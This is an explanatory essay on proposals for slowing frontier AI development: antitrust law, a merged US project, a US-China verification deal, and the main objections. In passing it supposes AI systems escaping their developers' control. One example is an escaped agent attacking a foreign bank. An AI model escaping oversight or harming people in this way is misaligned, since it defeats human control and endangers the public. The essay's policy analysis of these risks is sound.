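Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court did not accept harm from competition as a defence. Courts often allow agreements on testing standards, so AI companies would take much less legal risk by agreeing only on those than by agreeing to slow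 down.

According to Lawfare, a national security law publication, at least one leading company expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. The legal risk matters because this conditional promise is useful only if the companies can work out together what to stop and how to check.

Another article in Lawfare suggests laws to protect this kind of cooperation. It says regulators could also help without new legislation by announcing that they would weigh the benefits of genuine safety work against any harm to competition, instead of treating that work as automatically illegal. The economist Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can protect voluntary agreements between companies when the government approves them. The companies could then pay for outside checks and enforce coordinated delays.

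Any such protection would have to be narrow, since companies could otherwise use safety meetings to discuss prices or keep out new competitors. A law that orders everyone to slow down avoids this problem, because the companies don't have to agree on anything.

Competition law also doesn't prevent a company from slowing down alone. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued in 2026 that the situation had become so dangerous that each company should stop capability research whatever the others did. He thought this would make it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz wrote that he had become much less confident that Irving was wrong, though he didn't fully agree.

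### One national project

The United States could also remove domestic competition by merging its leading companies into a single project. Suppose three American companies are two months apart and China is eight months behind the first. The merged project would have no American rival, so its lead would grow from two months to eight. It would also have all three companies' chips and researchers. In *AI 2027*, the President does something similar by having the trailing companies' computing power sold to the leader.

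Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this idea for the research organisation Forethought in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They weren't sure whether a single project would reduce racing overall, because it would end the race between Western companies but China might respond by trying much harder. Their best guess was that a single project would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Customers and governments could no longer turn to another company if the project behaved badly, and whoever controlled it might use its AI to escape elections, courts and other limits on their power.

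*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues more broadly against a national race to superintelligence. People who favour such a race usually believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that if this is true, China would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the American project before it finished. A rushed project could also lose control of its AI, and one that succeeded could threaten democracy at home.

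They conclude that the two countries face a problem of trust. Each would prefer not to race if it were confident that the other wouldn't, so better ways to check on each other could change what both do. This is more hopeful than the usual prisoner's dilemma, but it assumes that both governments understand the danger.

A merged project would still have to choose to slow down. The United States had a single nuclear project in the 1940s, and its officials kept asking for more bombs. Merging the companies gives the people in charge more time, but it may hand the decision to officials who care mostly about staying ahead of China.

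### An agreement with China

Only an agreement between countries could remove the fear of foreign rivals as well as domestic ones. The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Its signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

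The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, which they said the world lacked. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Dean Ball, who signed and is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than the present one.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter partly to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. If every chief scientist would accept a slowdown but thinks the others would refuse, they may all keep racing needlessly. A public list of signatories helps correct that mistake. But signing a letter is easy, and it doesn't show that the same people would stop a profitable training run. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

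The US and Chinese governments have started much smaller. In September 2026, during a state visit by China's president, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents and further cooperation. The countries also have a dialogue on AI. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) reports that the US government increasingly depends on private companies to assess and control powerful AI. This could make it harder for officials to promise China how those companies will act.

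A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, for example if an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese bank, but it wouldn't limit how fast either country develops AI. An agreement that did would need inspections that find cheating before it produces a decisive advantage. If a secret project needed ten months to gain that advantage and inspectors found it within two, the other country would have at least eight months to respond. If inspectors needed a year, the agreement would depend mostly on trust.

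The countries would also have to agree on who moves first. The Baruch Plan failed partly because the United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs given up first. Limits that begin on the same day in both countries would avoid this dispute, although the country in front would still give up more.

### Amodei and the AI Futures Project

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want American rules and some agreement with China, but they disagree about how much American rules can achieve. Amodei relies mainly on controlling the pace of AI development within the United States. He thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian countries must not build powerful AI first. He would negotiate with China while keeping export controls on chips. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also argues that the United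 States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

Lifland thinks the American lead is much too short for that, so he would put far more effort into an international deal.

Domestic rules might give American AI companies extra time for safety work equal to their lead over China. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, and a law makes all its AI companies work at half speed. If China keeps its pace, it catches up after 16 months. American companies make eight months of ordinary progress in that time, so they gain eight extra months for safety work.

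But Lifland and colleagues point out that domestic pacing would also slow China, because its companies would have less to copy. If China slowed to three quarters of its usual speed, it would need 32 months to catch up, and American companies would gain 16 months.

That would be within the extra year or two Amodei hoped for, but far short of the decade in *AI 2040*. So the dispute depends mostly on how hard alignment is. Domestic rules could provide much of the necessary time without China's agreement if a year or two of good work is enough, but no plausible domestic rule would provide enough if alignment takes ten years.

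There is less disagreement about what to do first. Lifland and colleagues wrote that it might be good to begin with domestic regulation and expand it into an international agreement. They wanted this to happen as early as possible, because every month of domestic slowdown before a deal uses up some of the lead.

### People who oppose a slowdown

In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most common objection. "We can't pause," he said, because China won't, and if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". This is a serious argument against a long pause by the United States alone. It is much weaker against a waiting period that delays progress by a few weeks or months, unless China is close enough behind to take the lead in that time.

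Other opponents suspect that the companies want to protect themselves from competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to an approval process that established drug companies design to be too expensive for makers of generic drugs. The worry is reasonable, since a large company can afford auditors more easily than a small one, and limits on openly released models would help companies that sell access to theirs. Rules that apply only to the few companies with the most computing power would reduce this problem. A limit on compute for research would also restrict the leaders most.

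Many opponents of pacing also expect AI to progress more slowly than the companies expect. Mowshowitz argues that the progress they call fast is often slower than supporters of pacing would accept. If these opponents are right, a slowdown would delay better medicines and other benefits to prevent an intelligence explosion that wasn't going to happen. A rule that took effect only when automated research passed a certain speed would cause little delay in that case. Some would still object, because they don't want to give any group the power to decide how fast a technology develops.

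These objections have been fairly successful so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), which may improve the chances of a law. But Trump has resisted new safety rules, and without his support, a bill would probably need two-thirds of each house to override his veto.
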